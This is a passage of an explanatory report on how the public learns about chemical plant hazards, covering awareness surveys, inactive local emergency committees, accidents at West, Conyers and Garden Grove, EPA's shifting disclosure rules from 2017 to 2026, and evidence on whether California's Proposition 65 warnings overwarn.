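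Journalists were much better informed. All the journalists Vasu and Dimock interviewed in the two survey areas knew about the TRI. They used it in stories and to check what other sources told them, though they complained that it was sometimes incomplete or wrong. This fits the evidence that companies cut releases under pressure from intermediaries, not from the general public. Vasu and Dimock note that a few percent of several hundred thousand residents is still thousands of people, enough to put pressure on a plant if they organize.

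### People within a mile of a plant

A survey of a whole county includes many people who live far from any plant. *Measuring and Understanding Public Trust and Awareness to Prevent Chemical Incidents* (2002), from the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University, comes closer to testing whether exposed non-users knew about the hazard. The center used the accident histories in risk management plans to choose facilities across the United States, then telephoned 720 households within a mile of them. Half the households were near industries with frequent accidents and half were near industries with fewer.

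| Answer | Near industries with frequent accidents | Near industries with fewer accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of a local company that handled hazardous chemicals | 25% | 31% |
| Knew there was an LEPC | 41% | 38% |
| Had received advice on what to do in a chemical accident | 25% | 17% |
| Of those who received advice, thought it would tell them what to do | 77% | 87% |

The figure in the first row is uncertain because a chart in the same document gives overall awareness of local companies as 44 percent. More than half of the households were unaware by either figure. The share who knew of an LEPC may be too high, because the interviewer's question explained what such a committee does, and respondents could easily have assumed that one existed.

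The last two rows matter most for safety. Multiplying them shows that only about 19 percent of households near the more accident-prone industries, and 15 percent near the others, had received advice they expected to be able to follow. More than a quarter of all respondents did not know where to get up-to-date information during an accident. Among people who remembered a recent local accident, more than half said they had not received the information they needed in time.

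### What readers made of the figures

Vasu and Dimock held two focus groups with people from their survey. They handed out printed pages from three websites: a ranking of counties by cancer risk from air pollution, a campaigners' database and EPA's site. The participants found the terms "hazardous" and "toxic" confusing, and many wanted to know "compared to what." They wanted to find their own neighborhood and compare it with other places, and many said the data were useless otherwise. In Binghamton, people who tried EPA's website found it worthwhile but intimidating. Most wanted to know more about the chemicals and their health effects. These were sensible requests, since the number of pounds released doesn't by itself show how dangerous a release is to the people nearby.

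The survey researchers also mailed respondents data on local TRI facilities, in one of three formats, to test what they would do with it. According to Atlas, many did not review the material and "virtually no one took any action." Studies of house prices suggest that a few buyers did respond to the inventory, but a family that isn't moving has no such decision to make. Without guidance on how to use the data, residents could understand it and still do nothing. Cunneen and colleagues advised EPA to explain what it expected readers to do with the data, including whom to contact about a polluting plant.

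### When the local committee is inactive

Someone who wanted to know what a plant stored, and not just what it released, usually had to ask officials. But when EPA surveyed the state commissions that supervise local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) in October 2021, about a third of the committees were inactive or had an unknown status. EPA's *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions* (2023) counts 2,554 active committees, 635 inactive ones and 601 whose status the states did not know. States mainly blamed a lack of money and staff, and about 23 of the commissions had no operating budget themselves.

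Even an active committee may do little for residents. EPA counted a committee as active if it had done at least one of several things in the past year, such as meeting regularly, running an exercise or providing inventory information on request, so a committee that met regularly but ignored requests for information would count. An earlier poll of 1,151 committees, done for EPA in 1994, found that 21 percent were inactive or defunct, mostly in rural areas. But the two surveys used different methods, and some committees have since merged, so it's hard to say whether the system has declined.

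Suppose the committee in the coatings plant's town has stopped meeting. The neighbor can still get the plant's inventory form from the state commission, but a request for the isocyanate's safety data sheet has to go to the LEPC, where there may be nobody to answer it. EPA does not receive the inventory forms, so it can't take the committee's place.

A missing emergency plan is more dangerous than an unanswered letter because it affects the whole district. States reported 327 committees without a plan and did not know whether another 451 had one.

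State commissions received few requests from the public. For 2020, eight states reported none, eleven reported five or fewer, four reported fewer than 100, and one reported 600. Those figures exclude requests made directly to LEPCs, and the pandemic may have reduced the number of requests.

### Accidents as tests of the records

An accident can show why people lacked information. There are four main possibilities:

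- *Missing data*: the company had to file a report and didn't.
- *False data*: the company filed a report that misstated what it had.
- *Unread data*: the report was accurate, but the people who needed it had not read it.
- *Uncovered hazards*: no rule required the company to report the danger or plan for it.

Heavier fines could reduce missing and false data, but they would not make anyone read the forms or address hazards that the rules leave out.

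Nobody knows how much data is missing. In EPA's survey, 32 states had no way to find companies that should have filed inventory forms but never had. One state had people drive around looking for tanks and drums at places that had not reported, which brought 120 new facilities into compliance.

Much of what companies file may go unread. A few states told EPA that they collect the forms but can't afford to analyze them. EPA (2023) asked local planners in a newsletter, "Are you actually reading the Tier II reports?"

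In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there, and the explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had listed the ammonium nitrate on an inventory form filed with the state, but federal investigators concluded that the firefighters probably did not know it could explode. Reading the form would have shown them what was in the building and roughly how much, but they would also have needed a plan for fighting a fire there, which an inventory form doesn't provide. The company had to file a risk management plan for its ammonia but not for its ammonium nitrate.

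### Conyers, Georgia, 2024

On September 29, 2024, water from a corroded sprinkler reached pool-treatment chemicals in a Bio-Lab warehouse in Conyers, about 30 miles east of Atlanta. The chemicals reacted, caught fire and sent up a plume of smoke containing chlorine. About 17,000 people evacuated, and officials advised 90,000 to stay indoors, according to local reports cited in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Bio-Lab Conyers Final Investigation Report* (2026). The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the warehouse held nearly 14 million pounds of reactive chemicals. That was more than twice the 6.2 million pounds Bio-Lab had told the county to expect.

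The difference may not be due to false reporting. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Update* (2025), the lower figure was an estimate of "average inventory" from 2019, when the company was seeking a permit for a warehouse it had not yet built. The company said the permit set no limit on the quantity. The figure did not come from a yearly EPCRA inventory, so it can't be used to check whether those forms were accurate.

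In 2021 Bio-Lab applied to add a storage area outside the warehouse's firewall, and the county fire marshal approved papers that described the contents as plastics and cardboard. On the day of the fire, about 2.9 million pounds of oxidizers, which can make other materials burn, were outside the firewall. The description may have been false from the start or gone out of date, like the 2019 estimate.

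The clearest failure was that the risk management rule did not cover the chemicals, which can give off toxic gas when they get wet, although the board had been asking for wider coverage of reactive chemicals since 2002. Even a correct total would not have told residents how well the company maintained the building. Nine months before the fire, an inspection had found more than 1,100 corroded sprinkler heads.

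People in Conyers had some reason to know about the danger. In 2004, a fire broke out at the same site in a warehouse that held about 12.5 million pounds of pool chemicals and oxidizers (EPA, 2014). County firefighters had also dealt with a fire there in 2020. Because of that experience, they used as little water as possible when the warehouse roof caught fire in 2024.

Residents who knew about the earlier fires would still have needed a warning that another had begun while they slept. An employee called 911 at about 5:10 a.m. Emergency workers started knocking on doors near the plant at about 6:00, but the first alert to mobile phones went out at 7:40, about two and a half hours after the call.

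### The Los Angeles area, 2026

Residents of Garden Grove, in Orange County, had much longer to get away. On May 21, 2026, a tank of methyl methacrylate, a flammable liquid used to make acrylic plastic, overheated at a GKN Aerospace plant that makes aircraft windows. Officials ordered nearly 50,000 people to leave, according to LAist. The tank then cracked just enough to relieve the pressure, and officials lifted the last evacuation orders on May 26.

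During the emergency, residents could find out what to do. Cal Fire's *Incident Update Garden Grove HAZMAT* (2026) listed the boundaries of the evacuation zone and a community hotline number. Cal OES's *California mobilizes 785+ emergency personnel in Orange County hazmat response* directed people to an online map and mentioned information in several languages.

Residents could also see how far an explosion might reach. *Garden Grove Chemical Crisis Enters Third Day* (Hews, 2026) included a fire authority map with zones of severe, moderate and light damage, which covered nearby homes and part of the area around an elementary school. The map resembled the circle in a risk management plan, but the newspaper published it three days after the emergency began. Federal rules do not require a risk management plan for methyl methacrylate, so the neighbors had none to consult beforehand.

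Some of the facts were already in a federal database. After the emergency, CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, searched EPA data and found 14 facilities in California that had stored methyl methacrylate in 2024. Four had held about as much as, or more than, the amount that nearly caused the disaster. To run the same search before May, when the chemical was not yet in the news, a resident would have needed to know its name and have some reason to worry about it. LAist published a guide to checking on local industrial sites only after the evacuation, when people such as Deborah Morris-Quintero, who lives less than a mile from the plant, were asking how to prevent another emergency.

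The GKN case therefore involved a hazard the rules did not cover, and probably data that nobody read. Some data may also have been missing or false. CalMatters' *A chemical tank nearly exploded. Did California's regulators miss the signs?* reported that the district attorney had opened a criminal inquiry, and that it was unclear whether any single institution would give a full account of what went wrong.

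Sometimes even emergency responders don't know which chemical is involved in an accident. On September 8, 2026, a tank leaked in La Habra, also in Orange County, and photographs showed what looked like an orange haze in the sky. *Southern California authorities respond to a leak of an unknown chemical* (Weber, 2026) reported that afternoon that the leak was under control but that the fire department still could not identify the substance. The owner might have failed to file an inventory, or might have had too little of the chemical to be required to report it. Or officials might have had the right form but not yet traced the leak to a particular tank.

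### Whether advance information changes what people do

The evidence for information on how to respond is more encouraging. Systematic reviews by Carter and colleagues (2020) and Boyce and colleagues (2025) found that advance public information improves what people know about emergencies and what they intend to do in one. This is consistent with Atlas's finding that people did nothing with the TRI data. Readers of a table of releases have to work out what, if anything, they should do, whereas a leaflet can include instructions, such as to go indoors and close the windows when they hear a siren.

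People's intentions only partly predict their behavior. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another, but behavior shifted by only 0.36. If the same ratio held for chemical emergencies, a leaflet would change what people did by roughly half as much as it changed what they planned to do. The ratio could easily differ, because a police officer at the door may persuade someone who had never planned to leave, and a frightened parent may drive toward the gas to reach a child's school.

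The Texas A&M survey asked people whether they expected to know what to do, which is easier than doing it. The center also mentions an emergency planning commission in Louisiana, which concluded that many people go outside to find out what is happening when the sirens sound. In a toxic gas leak, that could expose them to the gas. A short instruction delivered in advance could correct this mistake without anyone having to understand pounds released or worst-case distances. It would help most in the first minutes of a leak, before officials can reach each home.

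## 2013 to 2026: four changes of course on chemical accident disclosure

After 2001, anyone wanting to read a local plant's risk management plan usually had to visit a reading room, ask local officials or file a freedom-of-information request. Between 2017 and 2026, EPA decided to make plants answer such requests themselves, repealed that duty, restored it for people living nearby, and then proposed to drop it again. EPA's judgment of the evidence on attacks changed much more over those years than the evidence did.

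### 2017 and 2019: a duty adopted and repealed

In August 2013, four months after the explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve safety and security at chemical plants. EPA's main response, a rule published in January 2017, included a new duty to inform the public. Anyone could ask a plant about its chemical hazards, and the plant had 45 days to answer. Plants also had to announce publicly, for example on a website or social media, what people could ask for and how. They had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a serious accident. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA final rule amends chemical plant risk management requirements* quotes an EPA official as saying the changes would protect emergency responders and the public "while preserving information security."

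EPA cited two studies to justify the disclosure duty. They indicated that when people can find out which chemicals local plants hold, house prices reflect the hazard better and communities use their emergency resources better. Only the second finding bears directly on safety.

EPA postponed the rule in June 2017. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, according to the agency's *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. But most of the key provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*.

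In December 2019 EPA repealed the duty to answer requests but kept the public meetings. It had concluded that the 2017 rule "underweighted security concerns," and relied on the Justice Department's 2000 report. That report dealt only with worst-case scenarios, so EPA had to extend the argument to more ordinary facts. It reasoned that the 2017 rule would let people gather those facts anonymously online, and that the facts together might reveal weaknesses nobody would notice from each one separately.

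### 2024: a right for people within six miles

In March 2024 EPA brought back the duty to disclose, but only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. The agency said the public needed to understand how facilities control hazards that could affect them. It cited two studies that found no sign that disclosure had contributed to the deliberate attacks they examined, and a review showing that informed communities were better prepared for accidents.

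EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within it. The limit therefore covers most of the people a toxic cloud could reach, but it leaves out some of those near the most dangerous plants. Suppose a plant's worst-case distance is 10 miles:

Area within 10 miles: 3.1416 × 10 × 10 = 314 square miles

Area within 6 miles: 3.1416 × 6 × 6 = 113 square miles

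About 64 percent of the area that the gas could reach is more than six miles from the plant. People who live there would have no right to ask unless they had some other tie to the area near the plant. Yet someone five miles from a plant could demand an answer even if its gas could travel only half a mile. A limit based on each plant's own worst-case distance would fit the danger better, but it would reveal that distance, which the government has tried to keep off the internet since 1999.

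When it issued the rule, EPA also opened the RMP Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the information in the plans, but not the worst-case scenarios. The tool undid much of the six-mile limit because anyone, anywhere, could look up a plant without contacting it.

Industry objected to the rule on security grounds. The American Chemistry Council argued in *ACC Calls on EPA to Change Course on Problematic Changes to RMP* that the rule removed safeguards adopted after the September 11 attacks, and that EPA had not shown enough public benefit to justify removing them.

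### 2025 and 2026: the website goes offline

In January 2025 a coalition of industry groups asked the new administration to shut down the website immediately, on the grounds that it gave the public sensitive security information. EPA took it offline in April, according to *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026), a comment for a network of researchers that tracks changes in federal environmental information. The website was still offline in May 2026.

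Chernila and Pacenza cite the March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and argue that neighbors and first responders had no access to the refinery's risk management plan. This is probably too strong for the responders, since EPA also shares the plans with state and local officials. Their own organization also keeps an online archive of plans. A determined searcher, including a hostile one, could have found the archive more easily than a resident who had never heard of such plans.

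In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring back the website in a reduced form and end the plants' duty to answer requests. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the text of the proposal, says these changes would keep information available while reducing costs and protecting security.

| | Asking a plant under the 2024 rule | Using the website proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | People with a home, job or other regular tie within six miles | Anyone |
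| How | Send a request and wait up to 45 days | Search by county or facility name, with no map |
| Chemical names, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency contacts and exercises | Yes | Yes |
| Safety recommendations the plant declined, about gaps between old and current standards | Yes | No |
| Languages | English and, on request, two others common in the area | No duty to translate |
| Record of who asked | The plant keeps it for five years | The plant keeps none |
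| Worst-case scenarios | No | No |

EPA argues that a county search would let residents discover plants they had not known about. It would do this better than a search by name alone, which doesn't help the many households that cannot name any hazardous plant nearby. But a family near a county line might search its own county, find nothing and never learn about a plant a mile away in the next county. In a large industrial county, residents would have to work out from a list which plants were close to them, which the map used to show at a glance.

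Removing the map would do much less to stop an attacker, who could still compile a national list by searching every county, by hand or with a short program, and then map the results. EPA could instead show each visitor only the plants near one address, but a program could enter thousands of addresses unless visitors had to prove who they were.

The public could comment on the proposal until May 11, 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year, according to its summary *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), but the rule was still a proposal in mid-November. Unless EPA finalizes it before then, plants must start answering requests under the 2024 rule on May 10, 2027. Plants have therefore had almost no experience answering residents under either the 2017 or the 2024 rule, and nobody knows how many people would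 ask.

### What the absence of attacks shows

The 2026 proposal restricts the website for security reasons, yet in the same document EPA writes that it knows of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to more crime or deliberate chemical releases. It also repeats the research it cited in 2024. Iaiani and colleagues (2021) tried to build a database of deliberate acts against chemical plants and found 84 documented incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. None of the terrorist events in the database took place at a North American process plant after the 1970s. (*Process industries* make products such as fuels and chemicals by treating materials in bulk. The finding leaves out pipelines and transport.)

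Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, two former officials of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), think this finding is misleading. In a comment published by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organization, they point out that the researchers could count only attacks that had happened and become public. Foiled plots would be missing, and the government keeps much of what it knows about them secret. Bean and Kolodny add that CISA screened people seeking access to high-risk chemical plants until Congress let the program lapse, and regularly found some with terrorist ties.

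Bean and Kolodny are right about the gap in the data, but foiled plots, like those the Justice Department cited in 2000, would not show that a public database helps attackers. Their comment's best-known examples don't show this either. A ransomware attack in 2021 led Colonial Pipeline to halt operations for six days, and Iranian hackers defaced control equipment at water plants in Pennsylvania. Neither attack released chemicals, and Bean and Kolodny offer no evidence that the hackers used risk management plans. If better evidence is secret, the public cannot check it.

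The lack of attacks is also weak evidence because the government has never let the public search the full set of worst-case scenarios online. A lack of attacks under that restriction can't show what would happen without it. The restriction may even have prevented attacks, although the research can't show that either.

The Public Data Tool was online for only about 13 months. Even if it had created an alarming 5 percent chance of an attack each year, the chance of no attack in those 13 months would still have been about 95 percent. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,500 with the confidence researchers usually want, they would need about 4,500 years without an attack. No realistic period without an attack can prove that publication is safe when attacks are this rare and could be this deadly.

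The TRI is a longer test of disclosure, though of less sensitive facts. EPA notes that it has made information about facilities and chemicals easy to find without increasing security risks. Attackers have had decades to use a searchable national list of plants and chemicals, with no known result. This supports publishing names and chemicals, but it is little evidence that publishing worst-case distances is safe, because the TRI doesn't contain them.

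Chernila and Pacenza answer the security objection differently, arguing that a release can't be both catastrophic enough to attract terrorists and too minor for people to need to know about it. That is a good argument for telling the neighbors, but it doesn't settle whether everyone else should have the same information. They also demand that EPA restore the full website or provide "irrefutable evidence" of harm, a standard nobody could meet for such a rare event.

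### One database or thousands of answers

Bean and Kolodny object most strongly to putting the information in one place. Under the 2024 duty, an attacker would have had to collect answers from thousands of plants and compare them by hand. They argue that with a single federal database, the government would do that work for the attacker. EPA raised this aggregation problem in 2019. The 2026 proposal would save companies money by creating the kind of central, anonymous source that the agency considered dangerous then.

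The comment overstates what the database would hold. It says one search could return a plant's off-site consequence analysis, but EPA proposes to keep that information in the reading rooms unless a company releases it voluntarily. The proposed contents also don't include the quantity of each chemical stored. An attacker could find plants that use chlorine and read about their past accidents, but would need more research to rank them by how many people their gas might reach.

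Bean and Kolodny also argue that the danger has grown since 2000 because language models and automated data collection make it easier to turn public records into a list of targets. This is plausible, although they give no case of an attacker doing so. But it weakens their distinction between one database and many separate sources. Scattered records are safer mainly because collecting them takes time and skill. If AI reduces the time and skill needed, an attacker gains less from a ready-made database, and scattering records protects the public less. Their argument then supports withholding the most dangerous facts wherever they are stored, while residents would still lose most from scattering the harmless ones.

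EPA said it coordinated with federal safety and security agencies while writing the 2024 rule. According to the Heritage Foundation comment, edits to a draft show that the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department raised similar concerns about security risks and that EPA largely dismissed those concerns. Both accounts could be true, since EPA could have consulted the agencies and still rejected their advice.

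### What disclosure would cost

EPA estimated that the information duties in the 2024 rule would cost plants $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza calculate that this is about $1,112 for each of the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023, which they call negligible for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Bean and Kolodny reply that many chemical facilities are small, some with five or fewer employees, and would struggle to produce documents in two extra languages. The average doesn't show how the burden varies with facility size, but EPA could have exempted small facilities from translation without canceling the whole duty.

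The information duties account for only about 5 percent of what the proposal would save. Most of the savings come from canceling requirements to study and adopt safer technology. EPA argues against those requirements by comparing their cost with the damage from past accidents at the plants they cover, which averaged $277.6 million a year from 2014 to 2023. It calculates that adopting the technology would have to prevent at least 60 percent of that damage to be worth the cost. The same test is much easier for disclosure to pass:

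$12.8 million ÷ $277.6 million = 4.6 percent

The true figure would be lower still, because the information duties apply to every facility with a plan, and those other facilities have accidents too. Nobody has shown that answering residents' questions prevents even that much damage. But the proposal repeats EPA's view from 2000 that publishing the plans would probably reduce accidents, so the agency itself expects some benefit.

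### Fewer accidents, by one count

EPA also argues that many plants were already preventing accidents successfully. Its figures give the following rates:

2014: 147 accidents ÷ 12,396 facilities = 11.9 per 1,000 facilities

2023: 81 accidents ÷ 11,510 facilities = 7.0 per 1,000 facilities

The number of accidents fell by 45 percent and the accident rate by 41 percent. The rates were calculated by dividing the counts by all registered facilities, but elsewhere in the proposal EPA gives the same counts for Program 3 facilities alone, the group with the strictest requirements. If the counts leave out accidents at other facilities, the rates are too low.

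Other counts are less reassuring. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, a campaign group whose figures Chernila and Pacenza cite, recorded 213 dangerous chemical incidents in 2025, 66 of them at facilities with risk management plans. By May 11, 2026, it had recorded another 105, including 26 at such facilities. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists, reported that releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 percent "in recent years." These figures don't necessarily contradict EPA's, because totals that include facilities outside the program can rise while accidents inside it become rarer.

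The decline also can't show whether disclosure works, because EPA's comparison ends before the 2024 rule and its website, and most of the key 2017 provisions never took effect. Neighbors still needed information despite the decline. From 2014 to 2023, 335 accidents harmed people, property or the environment outside the plants, or forced people to evacuate or take shelter, about one every eleven days.

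## 1996 to 2026: whether Proposition 65 warns too much

The fight over risk management plans was about whether information would reach the wrong people. Critics of Proposition 65 have a different complaint. They say Californians see so many warnings, often about slight risks, that they can no longer tell which ones are serious. This problem is known as *overwarning*. The complaint combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

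- *Businesses give too many warnings.* Researchers would have to count the warnings and find out how many accompany exposures below the legal threshold.
- *The warnings don't rank risks.* Researchers could compare the wording on products or places whose risks are very different.
- *People stop paying attention.* Researchers would have to show that people who see the warnings often notice them less, or act on them less, than people who rarely see them.

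Nobody has a full count of Proposition 65 warnings. A 2020 Los Angeles Times investigation, *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?*, reported that no public agency checks how many warnings businesses post. It also found that companies in every consumer sector add them without testing for the chemicals, so some are probably unnecessary. But Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) argue in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* that most products carry no warning, as anyone can confirm by walking down a store aisle. They suggest that a few alarming labels may be enough to make shoppers feel warned too often.

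Proposition 65 warnings don't rank risks, because the standard text doesn't include the size of the risk. Chewing tobacco was among the first products to carry a warning, and in 2019 an online retailer put one on a bikini. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, estimated that the cancer risk from the bikini could be as low as 1 in 7 million, a seventieth of the level at which the law requires a warning.

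### Which sign is more helpful?

It is harder to establish whether people pay attention to the warnings. In 1996 Clifford Rechtschaffen, a law professor, found that they had had mixed success, both in helping people make informed choices and in reducing exposure. Rechtschaffen used general principles of psychology to judge how well the warnings communicated. Rechtschaffen also recommended many improvements, and OEHHA, the state office that writes the rules, later adopted some of them, according to Polsky and Schwarzman.

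In 2015 OEHHA proposed new standard warnings, and many commenters doubted that they would work better than the old ones. After 27 years of warnings, the state had only anecdotal evidence that they informed anybody, so it commissioned a survey. The UC Davis Extension Collaboration Center's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015) reports the answers of 1,527 people waiting at 19 Department of Motor Vehicles offices. The sample resembled California's population, and people could answer in English or Spanish.

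The interviewers showed people old and proposed warnings side by side for eight subjects, including parking garages, fast food, furniture and petroleum products. The old garage sign advised people, especially pregnant women, to avoid engine exhaust. The proposed one told everyone not to stay longer than necessary and gave the address of a state website.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the old or the proposed warning more helpful? | More than 75% chose the proposed one |
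| Is a warning more helpful with or without the names of chemicals? | 66% chose the one with names |
| Is it easier to read with the names on their own line? (asked only of people who preferred names) | Almost 75% said yes |
| If you wanted more information, would you visit the website? | More than half were very or somewhat likely to |
| Would a QR code be helpful? | A little over a third said yes |

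These answers show which sign people preferred, but people can find a sign helpful without understanding it. People who didn't recognize the chemicals liked seeing the names about as much as people who did. A name may reassure readers that they could look the chemical up, even if they never do.

The survey also could not show whether people ignore the signs in daily life. The interviewers explained the law and then asked people to study two signs, so everyone was paying attention. They also asked how often each person had seen such a sign, but the published results don't compare the answers of frequent and infrequent viewers. That comparison would have been a first test of whether attention fades.

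Most of the warnings tested had little to do with people living near a plant. The closest was the petroleum warning, which mentioned exposures in and around refineries and chemical plants. People preferred the proposed version of this warning too, but less strongly than they preferred the proposed general product label or fast-food sign. Adding the names toluene and benzene helped least in the petroleum warning, and one of the two statistical tests showed no clear preference for the names. Nobody tested the quarterly letter or newspaper notice that a plant would use to warn a neighborhood.

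### Named chemicals and short labels

OEHHA adopted the new warnings in 2016, and they took effect on August 30, 2018. The required chemical name and website address help a reader who wants to know more, but they don't indicate whether the risk is closer to chewing tobacco's or a bikini's. The California Chamber of Commerce estimated that the new labels would cost companies between $410 million and $818 million over ten years.

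The 2018 rules left a gap by letting manufacturers use a short product label that named no chemical. OEHHA has since decided that short labels must name one too. OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) extended the transition period for businesses from two years to three, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects the change to be complete by 2028. Until then, shoppers may see both kinds of short label. The change does not affect warnings to neighborhoods.

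More recent research suggests that people still react to the warnings. In four consumer studies published in December 2025, people thought less of a product that carried a Proposition 65 warning and of the store that sold it. The strength of the reaction depended on the type of product and where people lived. This is evidence that not everyone ignores the warnings, although people in a study may look at a label more carefully than a hurried shopper would. A lower opinion of the product also doesn't show that people judged the risk correctly. Viscusi's tests in the law's early years found that consumers overreacted, treating the warnings like those on cigarettes.

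Whether people pay attention to a warning probably depends on what it tells them and whether they can do anything about it. Edward Weil, who used to enforce the law for the state, argued that hardly anyone notices a general sign on the door of an office building, but that people pay close attention to a warning that children's jewelry contains lead. A parent can easily buy a different necklace, while an office worker still has to enter the building.

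### What companies say they changed

David Roe, the law's main author, told the Los Angeles Times that "every warning is a failure." He wanted companies to remove the chemicals so they would never have to print the label. On this view, the most important readers of a warning are the managers who decide whether to put it on their product.

Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues asked such managers directly, in 32 interviews with business leaders at major manufacturers and retailers. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) gives the main results:

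- 78 percent of those interviewed said Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate products.
- 81 percent of the manufacturers used the law to find out which chemicals to avoid.
- 63 percent of the manufacturers said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California.

Many companies went further than the law required. According to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*, 41 percent of those interviewed removed listed chemicals entirely instead of reducing them to the safe harbor level. One reason was that the state sets that level as a daily dose, so manufacturers can't tell from it how much of the chemical a product may contain.

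A dispute over fishing lures shows how hard the conversion can be. A toxicologist working for the industry had to estimate how often people fish (18.3 times a year) and for how long (six hours). The calculation also needed estimates of how often they touch a lure, how much plastic softener rubs off on their fingers, and how often those fingers touch their mouths. A company that can replace the softener doesn't need to make these estimates.

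The interviews show how a warning can change a product before any shopper sees it, but not how often this happens. A manager who remembers one reformulated shampoo counts as much toward the 78 percent as one whose company changed hundreds of products. Large companies and leading "green" cleaning brands may also be more willing and able to reformulate than small businesses, and managers may like to describe their companies as responsible. But the companies were anonymous, so they could not use the interviews for publicity, and businesses have little reason to praise a law that many of them want to weaken.

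Small companies may well respond differently. Larry Plesent's Vermont Soap had replaced synthetic ingredients with plant-based ones. In 2015 California listed beta-myrcene, a natural compound in lemongrass and hops, because large doses had caused kidney tumors in male rats. Plesent could not afford to test everything, so he added a warning. It did not make the soap any safer, and it cost the company money when one customer demanded a refund on $7,000 worth of goods.

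### What blood and urine samples show

If companies removed listed chemicals, people's bodies should contain less of them. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for such a decline in blood and urine samples from a national health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year. They studied 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California listed 11 of them during that period, so the researchers could compare levels before and after listing.

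The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measured how much the level of a chemical changed among Californians after the state listed it, and compared this with the change among people in other states. They also adjusted for factors such as age, sex and income. Their model measures changes in the natural logarithm of the concentration, which convert to percentages. The results for bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some hard plastics, were:

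Outside California: −0.5, a fall of about 39 percent

In California: −0.4, a fall of about 33 percent

The gap between the two was too small to distinguish from zero, and so were the gaps in average levels for the other ten chemicals. The law could still have had an effect. If manufacturers changed their products nationwide, as many said they did, people in other states would have benefited as much as Californians. But the result would look the same if some other cause had reduced exposure everywhere.

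Other causes clearly contributed to the declines. Levels fell after listing for six of the 11 chemicals, but they also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California did not list during the study period. Federal limits, lawsuits and consumer campaigns were putting pressure on companies at the same time.

The before-and-after comparison can also mislead because the model doesn't account for trends that had already begun. For example, the comparison shows higher exposure to the plastic softener DiNP after California listed it in 2013. But levels had been rising for years before the listing, which kept the earlier average low, and the median fell by 65 percent between 2013–2014 and 2015–2016.

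Companies' substitution of unlisted chemicals for listed ones is better evidence that they were reacting to the list. The median level of BPA fell 15 percent between 2013–2014 and 2015–2016, while the level of bisphenol S, a close relative that was not on the list, rose 20 percent. An unlisted plastic softener, DiBP, also seems to have replaced a listed one, and the median level of its marker in urine rose 240 percent between 2001–2002 and 2015–2016. A company that replaces a listed chemical with a similar unlisted one can drop the warning, but its customers may be no safer. California added bisphenol S to the list several years after people's exposure to it began to rise.

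Knox and colleagues are most confident about DEHP, also a plastic softener. After California listed it for reproductive harm in 2003, companies settled well-publicized lawsuits by agreeing to remove it from products, and the state restricted some uses. Most listed chemicals can't be studied this way. Schwarzman says in Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They’re Quietly Dropping Them* that sample data exist for only a tiny fraction of the roughly 900.

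The samples also combine what people absorb from products, food and air, so they don't show whether anyone living near a plant was exposed to less. The main studies in the law's favor aren't fully independent of one another either, because Polsky and Schwarzman worked on both the interviews and the samples. Polsky had previously litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state.

### Lawsuits over slight risks

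Business groups answer that the law's harms outweigh any benefits. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025) says that the law abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" and encourages "bounty hunter" lawsuits that are expensive to fight. The comparison with a criminal trial is exaggerated, because the law's penalties are civil. But the burden of proof does fall on businesses, and many settle because going to court would cost more.

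In 2018, businesses paid $35 million in 829 Proposition 65 settlements, an average of about $42,000 each. Since 2000, nearly three-quarters of settlement money has gone to lawyers' fees. Lawsuits can also hurt businesses the law doesn't cover. Frank Grass, who ran a hemp powder business alone from home in Colorado, had too few employees for the law to apply, but still lost $5,000 to a lawsuit and closed the company.

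A case about tea shows how a lawsuit can produce neither a warning nor a safer product. In 2016 a frequent plaintiff accused more than three dozen tea companies of exposing customers to lead. Nineteen of them, led by Starbucks, fought the case and then agreed to a limit on lead. The attorney general objected that, according to the plaintiff's own tests, 15 of the 19 had never exceeded that limit. The judge approved the settlement anyway, with $480,000 for the plaintiff's lawyers and $105,000 in penalties. The plaintiff's lawyer maintained that even tea within the limit could expose people to enough lead to require a warning. If so, customers should have been warned, but none of the companies that settled put a warning on their packages.

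Meanwhile, a small online seller that had not tested its teas put a warning on every order it shipped to California. A shopper comparing its tea with a famous brand's might reasonably have concluded that the small seller's tea contained more lead, but the labels were not evidence of that.

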